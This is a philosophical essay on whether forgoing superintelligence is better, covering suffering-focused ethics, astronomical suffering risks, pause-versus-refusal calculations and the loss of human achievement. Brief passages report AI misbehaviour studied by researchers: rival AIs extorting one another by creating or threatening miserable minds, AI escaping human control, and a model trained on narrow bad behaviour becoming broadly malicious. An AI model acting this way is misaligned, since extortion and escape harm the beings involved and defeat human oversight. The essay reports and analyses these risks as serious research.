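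How small the fraction is depends on how much of the range of worthwhile experience is human, which the theory does not specify. Forethought treats the size of each region as a matter of moral judgement, since the aim is to capture only variety worth having. Someone who thinks that human love, art and understanding already cover most of what is worth experiencing can therefore accept the theory and still conclude that E loses little.

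## Suffering-focused ethics and the size of the future

Theories with a ceiling on value can make the loss from forgoing superintelligence small, but suffering-focused ethics can make forgoing it a gain. Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. A larger future could contain more of both, so the more weight a view gives to suffering, the less attractive a larger future becomes.

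Suffering-focused views would rank G above E if superintelligence ended the suffering on Earth and caused none elsewhere. Their case for forgoing it therefore rests on the gamble, and on a kind of future that is neither clearly G nor clearly B, in which most beings flourish while a vast number suffer.

### Four ways of putting suffering first

Strict negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering, and it gives happiness no weight of its own. The idea goes back to Karl Popper, who wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. Ord points out in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper meant this only as a rule of thumb for public policy, alongside tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny.

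Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends the strict view more radically, by denying that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own best moments, such as major accomplishments, he finds mostly relief, and nothing he would place above neutral. If he is right, the 10⁵² lives in G contain no happiness to offset any suffering they contain. But he admits that other people describe their experiences differently, and that he does not know what more to say to them.

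A milder view counts happiness but gives suffering extra weight. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering in the far future, supports such priorities with a story about two planets. A traveller can either fill an empty planet with a million happy beings or go to the other planet and make a thousand miserable beings happy. Many people would help the thousand. That choice is weak evidence for extra weight, though, because anyone who thinks like Narveson would also help them, on the grounds that they already exist. The essay offers better evidence in its observation that people tend to lose interest in extra happiness once a population is huge and thriving, but still think each additional miserable being is as bad as the last.

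On threshold views, some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness outweighs it. The Center asks readers to choose between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss in a machine that simulates a perfect life. Anyone who would rather die seems to believe that, at least in their own case, the bliss could not make up for the torture.

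Gloor (2017) holds in *Tranquilism* that a moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if that person has no craving for change, where a craving is a conscious need for something about the present experience to be different. Pleasure helps by driving out cravings, but deep contentment or absorption in a task does so equally well. Gloor imagines someone lying warm and half-asleep in bed who learns that the most intense pleasure of their life is available a short, cold walk away, though they would remember none of it afterwards. He thinks staying in bed is perfectly fine if they are comfortable and feel no longing to go.

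If Gloor is right, a contented person on Earth, who has no cravings, already has moments as good as any in G. Someone who never exists has no cravings either, so creating blissful people would add nothing. Gloor does not offer this as a complete moral theory, and he allows that achieving one's goals may also matter, which could give people other reasons to want a great future.

### One unhappy being in ten billion

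An s-risk is a risk of suffering far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means large compared with the future suffering that people can expect and could influence.

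They use an example to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. Suppose that a future contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Humanity has not lost its potential in any serious sense, but the event has probably created more misery than Earth has ever contained. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, a proportion that would amount to less than one person in today's population.

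To find out when this future becomes worse than no future at all, let each happy life be worth +1 and each unhappy life −1, and let w be the extra weight on suffering. The value of the future is then

10³⁵ − w × 10²⁵

This is zero when w is 10¹⁰. Someone who thinks suffering matters ten or even a million times as much as happiness should still prefer this future to nothing.

But the alternative here is E, which also has miserable people. The table assumes that E contains 10¹⁶ human lives, one in a thousand of them miserable. It leaves out animals.

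| Weight on suffering | Value of E | Value of the cosmic future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| 10⁶ | −10¹⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| 10¹⁰ | −10²³ | 0 |
| 10¹² | −10²⁵ | −10³⁷ |
| Only suffering counts | −10¹³ | −10²⁵ |

The Earthbound future becomes worse than nothing when the weight on suffering reaches about a thousand. The cosmic future does so only at about ten billion, because a smaller share of its people are miserable. Between those weights, only the cosmic future is better than nothing. Extra weight on suffering therefore favours a small future over a large, mostly happy one only when the weight is enormous.

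Moderate weights matter much more if superintelligence might lead to a mostly miserable future. If B contains as much misery as G contains happiness, and E is negligible compared with both, the highest tolerable chance of B is 1/(1 + w). This is one half if suffering and happiness count equally, as before, but about 9% if suffering counts ten times as much and about 1% if it counts a hundred times as much.

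Althaus and Gloor put the same point in terms of an exchange rate, the amount of happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. A gamble on the long-run future is worth taking only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that rate. They report that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement have estimated the ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think this estimate is far too high given how little anyone knows about the future, though they agree that the ratio is probably above one.

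Downside-focused values are those that, given the facts, mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely, while upside-focused values mainly recommend making very good outcomes more likely. The label depends on both values and predictions. Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally is downside-focused if they expect the future to go terribly. Someone who gives suffering fifty times the weight of happiness is still upside-focused if they trust the million-to-one estimate.

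Ord doubts that a weight such as ten or a million means anything, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of one matters exactly as much as a unit of the other, so the weight w is 1 by definition. If we instead measure them by how much they contribute to a person's own well-being, the weight has a meaning, but it implies that some trade-offs are bad even though they leave the person better off.

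### Suffering that no happiness outweighs

On a threshold view, if even one of the 10²⁵ unhappy beings suffers badly enough, the 10³⁵ happy beings do not compensate for that suffering, and neither would ten billion times as many. If all 10²⁵ were only mildly unhappy, the threshold would not apply.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that this striking view follows from assumptions that many people find plausible. Call a life "barely bad" if it is almost but not quite worth living. He assumes that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of barely bad ones. He also assumes that adding excellent lives makes the world worse if enough bad lives come with them, even barely bad ones. The remaining assumptions are that any two populations have a ranking, that the ranking is transitive, and that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference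 to it. Applied to E and G, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than some number k of barely bad lives. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times k barely bad ones, which contradicts the first assumption. So one tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.
2. Add the 10⁵² splendid lives of G to E. By the second assumption, adding enough barely bad lives as well would make the result worse than E.
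3. Replace all those barely bad lives with a single tortured one. By step 1, this makes things worse still. So E is better than E with 10⁵² splendid lives and one tortured life added.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, and considers what we would have to accept to avoid it. Average and variable-value views avoid it because they let unaffected people change the ranking of populations. The total view avoids it because it implies that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of torture. One could also hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad ones could outweigh them. Denying that every pair of populations can be ranked helps less, because a future with enough tortured lives would still not be better than an empty one. Each of these alternatives has drawbacks, so the threshold view deserves serious consideration even from people who find its conclusion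 incredible.

Defenders of suffering-focused ethics often appeal to Omelas, a city in a story by Ursula Le Guin whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens who learn of the child walk away, and many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the way the city uses the child. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives far away and the city gains nothing from its misery, but rescuing it would still destroy everyone's happiness. In that case, he no longer feels that the happiness must be sacrificed.

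Ord objects that the threshold has to lie somewhere. A long series of pains could run from agony down to a pinprick, each barely different from its neighbour. If none is infinitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it.

*Pessimism about the Future* takes an hour of torture by electric shock as its threshold and compares this threshold to the one for baldness. We know that a man with no hair is bald and that a man with thick hair is not, even if we cannot say which hair makes the difference. The comparison explains why nobody can locate the threshold, but not why crossing it should matter so much. For that, the paper relies on the claim that agony differs in kind from ordinary pain.

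The paper also considers a long and happy life containing the same hour of torture, split into 3,600 widely separated seconds. Many people would accept such a life, though they might refuse an unbroken hour of torture. One possible reply is that much of what makes torture terrible, such as dread and despair, takes time to develop. The paper concludes only that pessimism about the future is as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement.

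### A small chance of disaster against a billion years on Earth

Severe suffering would continue even without superintelligence. Knutsson argues that sentient beings on Earth already fare terribly overall, once we count cruelty between humans, the animal industry, and wild animals that starve, fall ill or die soon after birth. If E lasts a billion years, its suffering could last as long.

Suppose superintelligence would end all this suffering if it went well, but has some chance of leading to a future with 10²⁵ miserable beings. If only the number of miserable lives matters, forgoing superintelligence is better when that chance exceeds the number of miserable lives in E divided by 10²⁵. The table covers several possible sources of misery separately.

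| Miserable lives on Earth | Number in a billion years | Chance at which the options are equal |
|---|---|---|
| One human in a thousand | 10¹³ | One in a trillion |
| Nine billion farmed chickens a year | 9 × 10¹⁸ | About one in a million |
| Bristlemouth fish | 10²³ | One in 100 |
| All ants | 10²⁵ | 100% |

Nine billion is roughly the number of chickens that American farms raised for meat in 2007. The row for bristlemouths, a deep-sea fish, is based on a hundred trillion alive at a time, the low end of Mogensen's estimate. The last row is based on his figure of 10,000 trillion living ants. Both rows use a lifespan of one year. The last row implies that Earth could contain as much misery as the cosmic future, but only if an ant's life can be as bad as the life of one of those 10²⁵ beings.

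Few people would accept that, and even the case of the chickens is controversial. Knutsson cites two specialists who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, one gave a score of 3 and the other −8. Mogensen suggests that many short animal lives may be only barely bad, in which case a threshold view would ignore them. Someone with such a view would compare only the worst lives, and a very small chance of an s-risk could determine their conclusion.

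This reasoning has the same weakness as the total view, because it lets a tiny chance of an enormous outcome decide the question. A person who distrusts a theory that would gamble on superintelligence at odds of one in 10³⁶ should also hesitate to renounce it over a one-in-a-trillion chance of an s-risk. The argument is much stronger if that chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, so it depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to cause suffering and how much suffering it would prevent.

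### The objection from ending all life

If only suffering matters, anyone who could painlessly kill everyone should apparently do so. Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in Swedish in 1955, against a theory of his own, and R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958. Threshold views face a version of it, since someone will almost certainly suffer terribly if life continues.

Knutsson answers that utilitarianism based on the total view is at least as vulnerable to this objection, because it would approve of killing everyone and replacing them with beings whose total well-being was even slightly greater. Superintelligence makes this less far-fetched, since an AI with such values might use humanity as raw material for happier minds. Knutsson finds killing for that purpose harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering, which people already accept when they put down an injured animal. His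 reply works against someone who would abandon negative utilitarianism for the total view, but not against someone who thinks both kinds of killing are monstrous.

He also doubts that killing everyone would minimise suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, and if all sentient life died, it could evolve again. Artificial intelligence may be the most likely cause of extinction, but it could also spread suffering through space.

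Another reply separates the value of outcomes from the rightness of acts. Mogensen notes that a threshold view only ranks populations, and that people may have strong reasons to preserve humanity independent of this ranking. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* adds that it is reasonable to deny that extinction would be bad, especially if it came about because people chose not to have children. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism by replacing suffering with the frustration of needs, including the need for autonomy, so that the theory no longer demands an end to all sentient life.

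Forgoing superintelligence kills nobody, so this objection counts against the theories, not the choice to forgo it. But it shows that a strict negative utilitarian has little in common with someone who loves the Earthbound future. The negative utilitarian regards E as at best the lesser evil, and thinks an Earth on which life had peacefully died out would be better.

### Ordinary happiness and the pains people accept

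Ord asks us to imagine a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people will have only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. Counting happiness only to break ties between options with equal suffering does not help much, because the theory would still require sacrificing the whole utopia to save one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose.

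Ajantaival (2021), in *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, replies that enjoyable and enriching experiences often do much to reduce suffering, so even a purely suffering-focused person has good reason to value them. This works better as a defence of everyday life, where rest, friendship and pleasure do keep people from misery, than as an answer to Ord, who stipulates that the lost happiness has no such effect. The joys of people in distant galaxies would not reduce anyone's suffering on Earth, so the reply can justify valuing ordinary happiness without restoring the value of G.

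The Center on Long-Term Risk defends contentment more directly, with a thought experiment. A thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect peace in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes. Nobody can save them, but pressing a button would fill the temple with a harmless gas that causes extreme euphoria. Pressing it seems kind, but hardly urgent. Turning the mild discomfort of a thousand people into agony would be terrible, so changes above contentment seem to matter much less than changes below it. The example is persuasive about urgency, but it does not show that euphoria is worth nothing, since most people who felt no urgency would probably still press the button.

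Ord's main objection is that people willingly accept pain for the sake of joy, as when they train at the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, measured by their own well-being. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the trade is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the theory implies that the trade is bad even though it benefits everyone.

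In reply, the Center distinguishes trade-offs within a life from trade-offs between lives. Someone on a beach may gladly cross hot sand for a swim. Now suppose a computer could create some separate moments of burning feet and many more of pleasant swimming, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less clear that the pleasant moments would justify the painful ones, because whoever felt the pain would get nothing in return.

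On this reply, the extra weight would apply to whole lives, as it does in the calculation with 10²⁵ unhappy beings. The gym and theatre examples are then no longer a problem, because each life already includes the joys that made its pains worthwhile. But a version of Ord's objection remains, because each being in that cosmic future has a one-in-ten-billion chance of misery, and many people would accept far worse odds for a splendid life. The suffering-focused answer is that nobody who never exists needs that splendid life, while the miserable beings really do suffer. How convincing this is depends largely on one's view of the procreation asymmetry.

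### Compromise with people who want a cosmic future

The leading writers who hold these values reject using any means necessary to stop superintelligence. Knutsson says that nobody should advocate or engage in violence, and the Center on Long-Term Risk wants its activism to be non-violent and cooperative.

Some of their reasons are strategic. People with different goals can each lose a great deal by fighting, and Knutsson thinks that accommodating what others want makes people more likely to achieve their own most important aims. Althaus and Gloor also appeal to moral uncertainty, since someone who may be wrong about the value of happiness has reason to keep good futures possible. They add that other views often have their own legitimacy.

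They conclude that people who want to reduce s-risks should seek a compromise with those who want humanity to have a cosmic future, and should work on what could go wrong in it. A compromise is possible because the two sides care most about different outcomes. Someone who wants 10³⁵ happy lives loses almost nothing by helping to prevent 10²⁵ miserable ones alongside them, and preventing those is nearly everything the suffering-focused side has at stake. Permanently renouncing superintelligence would give the suffering-focused side much of what it wants but take away almost everything the other side hopes for.

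## Whether superintelligence would cause or prevent suffering

Someone who puts preventing suffering first has reason to forgo superintelligence only if building it would increase expected suffering, and that depends on more than their values. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe disasters that a superintelligence might cause, and others that could happen without one and that only a superintelligence might be powerful enough to stop. Forgoing superintelligence would avoid the first kind of disaster but leave humanity to face the second without its help.

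### Suffering inside computers

Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built vast numbers of worker robots or software assistants might therefore make them capable of suffering, if that was the most efficient way to get the work done. Sotala and Gloor call this the problem of suffering subroutines. They add that such workers might feel little joy. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific responses to specific threats, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build up a creature's own skills and resources. A central planner that already met its workers' needs would therefore have more use for fear than for joy.

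A superintelligence could cause suffering even if it cared about welfare. An AI that cared only about humans might ignore the suffering of every other kind of mind. A total utilitarian AI that took Bostrom's figures for the value lost through delay literally might settle the galaxies with suffering robots, if designing painless ones took longer.

The risk depends on whether computers can be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer system could have subjective experience. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. Even if computers can be conscious, a superintelligence's workers might not be. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people need conscious attention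 mainly for unfamiliar tasks, whereas a superintelligence might have mastered everything, like an experienced driver on a familiar road. Brian Tomasik partly agrees. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he suggests that once an AI's factories were running, most of the work might be mechanical, with a few intelligent supervisors to deal with surprises.

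A superintelligence might also simulate sentient beings deliberately. It could create conscious copies of people to study human psychology and delete them afterwards. It could rerun the evolution of life to estimate how common alien civilisations are, which might repeat the suffering of wild animals many times. Tomasik doubts that anyone could simulate a planet exactly on a computer smaller than the planet itself, which may limit how many such worlds an AI could run. But a rougher simulation would probably still model the organisms in detail, and they are the part that might suffer.

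### Conflict, cruelty and near misses

Powerful AIs in conflict with each other might cause suffering on purpose. If one of them cares about suffering, another can create miserable minds, or threaten to, to extort concessions. This complicates an otherwise attractive safety measure, which is to give an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if its main goals turn out to be faulty. Sotala and Gloor recommend research on fallback goals but warn that an AI whose fallback was to reduce suffering would give its rivals a reason to create more.

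Recent work at the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on conflict and malice. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research, some of it by the Center's own staff, showing that a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can become broadly malicious. The Center has also investigated whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but it had not published the results by the time of the review. Its other main project concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AIs bargain that leave no party worse off. For example, two AIs might agree that if negotiations fail, they will accept the likely result of a war without fighting it.

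By its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk had narrowed its work on AI personalities to malevolent ones and published a new research agenda on bargaining. Both projects aim to make advanced AI less dangerous if it arrives, not to stop superintelligence, and the Center warns that even this kind of work can backfire.

Humans in control of a superintelligence might also use it cruelly. Sotala and Gloor imagine societies that keep criminals alive indefinitely to torture them, and computer games in which each player can hurt thousands of conscious characters. If the first superintelligence gave everyone a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions, some people would almost certainly fill theirs with victims.

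An AI with nearly the right values might be more dangerous than one with completely alien values. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has little reason to fill the universe with human-like minds, but one that tries to create happy human lives might simulate them too crudely and produce enormous numbers of people with severe mental disorders. A small error might even reverse an AI's goal, so that it maximised what people most want to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that it could not learn from such a reversal what people would find worse than death. Sotala and Gloor are fairly hopeful about safeguards like this, because preventing an AI from creating a terrible future seems much easier than making it create an excellent one.

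### Suffering that superintelligence might prevent

Bostrom objects that forgoing superintelligence is not a "risk-free baseline", because humans and animals would keep suffering and other new technologies would bring their own dangers. A superintelligence might cure diseases and replace animal farming, which killed an estimated 68 billion animals worldwide in 2012. But humanity might do much of this without superintelligence. Ben West argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", and that they farm animals cruelly because it is the most efficient way to produce meat. If so, they would stop once meat grown from cells was cheaper. West admits that the same laziness could lead people to tolerate games full of conscious characters.

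Competition is harder to deal with, because it can push a whole society towards outcomes that nobody wants. Bostrom describes an economy in which most minds are computer copies of human brains that work all the time. If anxious or unhappy copies were the most productive, anyone who insisted on using happy ones would be outcompeted. The economist Robin Hanson expects such copies to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his forecast depends on profit and wellbeing happening to coincide. A superintelligence could end the competition by becoming a singleton, a single decision-maker with power over the whole world. Sotala and Gloor consider a world government unlikely to form soon, so they regard superintelligence as the most likely route to a singleton. If it wanted to, a superintelligence with that power could prevent almost any kind of suffering.

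Carl Shulman offers a more general reason for optimism. A future civilisation might devote some of its resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, and some, perhaps out of malice, to producing as much suffering as possible. Even a weak preference for kindness might then make happiness outweigh suffering overall, though that would not reassure someone who gives priority to preventing suffering.

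In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) doubts that humans would prevent more suffering in space than they caused. People could try to rescue wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, whereas settlers could take Earth's wildlife with them. He worries more about computation. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds than nature ever supported. Unless suffering was extremely rare among those minds, total suffering would rise even if the civilisation ended all suffering in nature.

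Humanity might still reduce suffering by colonising space before a crueller civilisation did. Tomasik supposes that colonisation guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and colonisation by aliens would cause 1. If humans were certain to stay in control, colonising would be better whenever the chance that aliens would otherwise come was above 50%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that something else, such as a rogue AI, takes control of Earth's colonisation and causes as much suffering as the aliens would. The expected suffering from colonising would then be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units, so colonising would be better only if the chance of aliens were above 75%. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come, though he says different assumptions could reverse the result.

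### Human control compared with AI control

If only suffering counts, it is far from obvious that a future under human control would be better than one in which AI had escaped that control, although people who worry about AI usually assume so. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik illustrates the comparison with scores he says he made up, in which negative numbers stand for suffering caused and positive numbers for suffering prevented.

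| Source | AI outside human control | AI guided by human values |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | |
| Preserving and simulating wild nature | | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Discoveries that let it create more of the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
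| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

On these scores, AI guided by human values would cause slightly more suffering because people would want many more conscious simulations, even though its designers would have more empathy. But if those simulations scored −80 instead of −100, such AI would cause slightly less. Tomasik warns of "huge error bars".

In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. He describes most of his numbers there as quick intuitive guesses, so this estimate suggests that he hardly knows. Human control would look more promising if the AI did what people would want after learning more and reflecting for longer, a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. But Tomasik gives only a 0.5% chance that humanity's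 AI will follow a design very close to this.

His list also gives a 72% probability that even space colonisation inspired by human values would cause more suffering than it prevented. This figure is more relevant to forgoing superintelligence than the 52%, which comes from a comparison of two futures that both have advanced AI.

The essayist Magnus Vinding used the 52% figure in *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024) to question the case for an AI pause. He considers it highly uncertain, on almost any impartial set of values, whether any realistic pause would be beneficial. He does not oppose campaigns for a pause, but he thinks people who want to reduce suffering can probably do more by working directly on the worst outcomes. He thinks preventing horrific futures under human control is roughly as morally urgent as preventing them under AI control.

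The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* expresses similar doubts, warning that progress in aligning AI with its designers' goals may make misuse more likely and that pausing AI also "raises difficult questions". The Center leans towards work that would be useful in many futures, such as research on artificial suffering and on cooperation between AIs.

### A pause and a permanent refusal

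A pause mainly affects who will control superintelligence when humanity builds it. It would give safety researchers more time, which should make human control more likely. It might also give more countries and companies time to catch up, which would increase the risk of conflict between rival AIs. If humanity permanently forgoes superintelligence, nobody will control one, so Vinding's doubts about a pause do not apply. His worry about human control involves humans who have superintelligence, and without it they would have much less power to cause suffering on a cosmic scale.

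An example with invented probabilities shows the difference. Let one unit be the suffering in 10¹⁹ miserable lives, about as many as American chicken farms would produce in a billion years. An astronomical disaster contains 10²⁵ miserable lives, or a million units. Suppose that:

- if humanity builds superintelligence now, humans have a 50% chance of controlling it, and a pause raises that to 90%;
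- the chance of an astronomical disaster is 2% under one kind of control and 4% under the other;
- if superintelligence does not cause a disaster, it ends all suffering on Earth;
- if humanity forgoes superintelligence, Earth's suffering continues at one unit, and there is a 1% chance of an astronomical disaster from some other cause.

If human control is the safer kind, building after a pause gives a risk of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2%, or 22,000 expected units of suffering. The table also shows what happens if human control is the more dangerous kind.

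| Policy | Human control is safer | Human control is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Pause, then build | 22,000 | 38,000 |
| Forgo permanently | 10,001 | 10,001 |

Whether a pause helps depends entirely on which kind of control is safer, and Tomasik is almost evenly divided on that question. Forgoing superintelligence is best whichever kind is safer.

The amount of suffering on Earth makes little difference. Counting bristlemouth fish as miserable too would raise the figure for forgoing superintelligence only to about 20,000 units. Earth's suffering would be decisive only if ants also counted fully. Even then, the superintelligence would have to be willing to end suffering in nature, which some environmentalists would oppose.

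The result is far more sensitive to the 1% chance of a disaster from another cause. If that chance were 5%, forgoing superintelligence would lead to about 50,000 units and be the worst policy in both columns. The size of the disaster matters as much as its probability. If disasters without superintelligence would be a hundred times smaller, even a certain one would add only 10,000 units, and forgoing superintelligence would still be the best policy.

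An attempt to forgo superintelligence permanently might also fail. Tomasik expects that someone will keep developing the technology unless others take extreme measures, and that whoever develops it will end up with most of the world's power. If he is right, the attempt could merely delay superintelligence and leave the least cautious people in control. He therefore recommends compromise, as do Althaus and Gloor.

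Even a lasting refusal to build superintelligence might not prevent every astronomical disaster. In the Earthbound future E, humans stay on Earth in their own bodies, so the main remaining danger would probably come from aliens. But humanity could forgo superintelligence and still create conscious computers no cleverer than people. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If that is right, a disaster as large as the one in the example would not require leaving the solar system, though capturing that much energy might be impossible without superintelligence.

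The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median probability of 50% that someone will create digital minds by 2050. Most thought this unlikely before AI reached roughly human-level general ability, which is still well short of superintelligence. Their median forecast, assuming the first digital minds arrive by 2040, was that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. The experts disagreed on whether these minds would experience more happiness or more suffering, but leaned slightly towards happiness.

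Someone who wants to forgo superintelligence to prevent suffering has reason to want limits on digital minds too. When Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium on creating them until 2040, respondents were divided but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give society time to prepare, while opponents worried that people would then create digital minds later, when more was at stake.

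## Achievement and meaning when machines do everything better

A future in which superintelligence ended all suffering and harmed nobody could still lack something people care about. If machines did everything better, nobody would need humans to cure diseases, prove theorems or grow food. Some theories count achievement or meaning as part of a good life, separately from pleasure. On these theories, people in the good future G might lose something that people in the Earthbound future E would keep.

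### What makes something an achievement

Bradford's *Achievement* (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product need not be worth anything in itself. Standing on top of Everest benefits nobody, but climbing there is an achievement, while arriving by helicopter hardly is. Difficulty depends on the person, so a man with one arm achieves something when he ties his shoelaces. Competence matters because someone who has no idea what they are doing can succeed by accident. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin, if the person deserves credit for the success.

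Bradford explains why difficulty is good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that exercising characteristically human capacities is good. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), which she cites, focuses on bodily powers, theoretical reason and practical reason. Hurka thinks people use practical reason best when they carry out long-term goals that organise many smaller ones. Someone who spends twenty years building a cathedral has thousands of smaller goals, while someone who asks a machine for one has only a single goal. Bradford adds the will to these capacities, and thinks people exercise it whenever they do something hard. On her view, an achievement is therefore good even if its product is worthless, though a valuable product makes it better.

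Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, puts more weight on what people work at. She thinks meaning arises when people love things worthy of love and actively engage with them. In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever. If they drugged him to make him love the task, he would feel fulfilled, but his efforts would achieve nothing. Wolf thinks a life devoted to sudoku has the same defect. Basketball, philosophy and caring for a disabled partner don't have this defect, because their value doesn't depend on the person's own interest in them. But people must also care about that value. If the stone happened to scare vultures away from a village, and Sisyphus didn't care, his life would be no more meaningful.

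Wolf has also written that a meaningful life needs some success. The MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* (2019) lists her examples of people who fall short. One is a scientist who has nearly finished her life's work when someone else announces the same result.

### What superintelligence would change

Suppose a medical researcher in G wants to cure a disease. Superintelligence changes her position in three ways:

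1. She has no need to make an effort, because she can ask for the cure and have it that afternoon.
2. If she asks, the cure is not her achievement. She set the process going, but she contributed no more skill than a helicopter passenger contributes to reaching a summit.
3. If she refuses to ask and finds the cure herself after thirty years, her success makes no difference, because patients have had the machines' cure all along.

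A medical researcher can keep both the effort of finding a cure and the credit for it by refusing to ask the machines. But her work won't matter to patients unless they refuse the machines' help too, and it would be seriously wrong to keep the machines' cure from them so that she could provide one herself.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call losses of this kind "achievement gaps". They argue, according to Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024), that automation threatens meaningful work by reducing people's chances of achieving something through it. Even people who keep their jobs can lose these chances. For example, a warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm still gets tired, but no longer has to work anything out. Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, on which such gaps may appear, from a stronger one. The weak version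 is easy to accept, since people who lose one kind of achievement may find others. But superintelligence might leave no other field in which anyone needs human effort.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how exposed occupations are to automation with how satisfying and meaningful people find them. In data from 2013, the jobs that were easiest to automate were less satisfying and meaningful. That pattern had disappeared in data from 2023, when the exposed occupations included teachers, therapists and senior executives. Exposed jobs won't necessarily be lost, but the comparison suggests that forgoing superintelligence would not be enough to protect meaningful work. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom said that ordinary software, written for one task at a time, could in principle give humanity most of the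 abilities that superintelligence would.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is less worried. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that mathematicians mainly seek understanding, and that a proof is only a means of checking what they find. For example, Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but Galois later explained why and transformed algebra. If machines take over proofs, Klainerman expects people to keep supplying the ideas, and he doubts that machines will soon be able to do that too. His argument is about AI that can't supply such ideas, but a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them as well.

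### Whether it matters who does the work

*Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* argues that someone who wants a meaningful life wants to be the person who succeeds, and not merely for the project to succeed. In its example, two scientists, Andy and Beth, both hope to cure cancer, but there is only enough money for one of them. If Beth gets the money and finds a cure, patients lose nothing, but Andy loses something he reasonably wanted, as every scientist does in G.

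Lederman argues in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that being first doesn't matter in itself. If an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think Fleming's life any worse, because he still saved many people. But the example works only because the alien kept the drug to itself. If it had shared penicillin with humanity, Fleming would have saved nobody by discovering it again, and the researcher in G is in much the same situation.

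Lederman accepts that serving other people's needs is good in itself and that it would be a real loss if this work ended. The young Karl Marx thought that people fully realise their nature only through such work, and Agatonović (2025) raises a related worry about Bostrom's utopia, since work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. But Lederman denies that the loss would outweigh the gains. He compares the loss to the disappearance of an Italian valley's dialects, which have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. People can grieve for the dialects without wanting to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal. He also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's diseases because one can no longer be a hero.

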